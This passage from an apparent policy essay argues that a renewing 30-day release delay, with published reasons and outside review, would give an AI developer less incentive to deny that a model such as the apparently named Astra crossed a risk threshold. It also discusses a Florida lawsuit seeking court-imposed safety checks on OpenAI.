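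The other way is a milder default, such as a 30-day delay during which the developer must publish its reasons for going ahead. In the earlier example, a full delay cost the developer 20 units and a catastrophe would cost it 100, so it benefited from delaying only if the chance of catastrophe was above 20%, compared with 2% for the public. If the milder delay costs 2 units and prevents catastrophe just as well, the developer's figure falls to 2%. If it prevents only half of catastrophes, the figure is 4%. Either way, the developer has much less reason to deny that the model has crossed the threshold.

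A delay with reasons also doesn't commit anyone to particular safeguards. If it had applied to Astra from 7 August, it would have ended on 6 September, only three days after the release actually began. The main benefit would have been a deadline for OpenAI to publish the Critical standard it was using, so that outsiders could criticise it before the release.

The critics would still reasonably object that a company could publish a poor argument and release a dangerous model on the thirty-first day. The delay could prevent this by renewing every 30 days until an outside group accepted the company's reasons. At 2 units a month, a developer would have to fail ten times before it lost as much as under the original default. A developer with good evidence would lose very little, while one with bad evidence would face a near halt. The pressure would return as the losses grew, but it would fall on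 the outside group.

That combination mostly answers both objections, as long as the company can't abolish it when a delay becomes expensive. If looser wording applied only to models that hadn't started training, a model already delayed would stay delayed, though the company could try to change that provision too.

A court or a legislature could impose a default that the company cannot amend. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who sued OpenAI in June, has asked for a temporary injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Under such an order, a model would stay unreleased if OpenAI and the outside checkers did nothing, and OpenAI would have to persuade a judge to change the rule.
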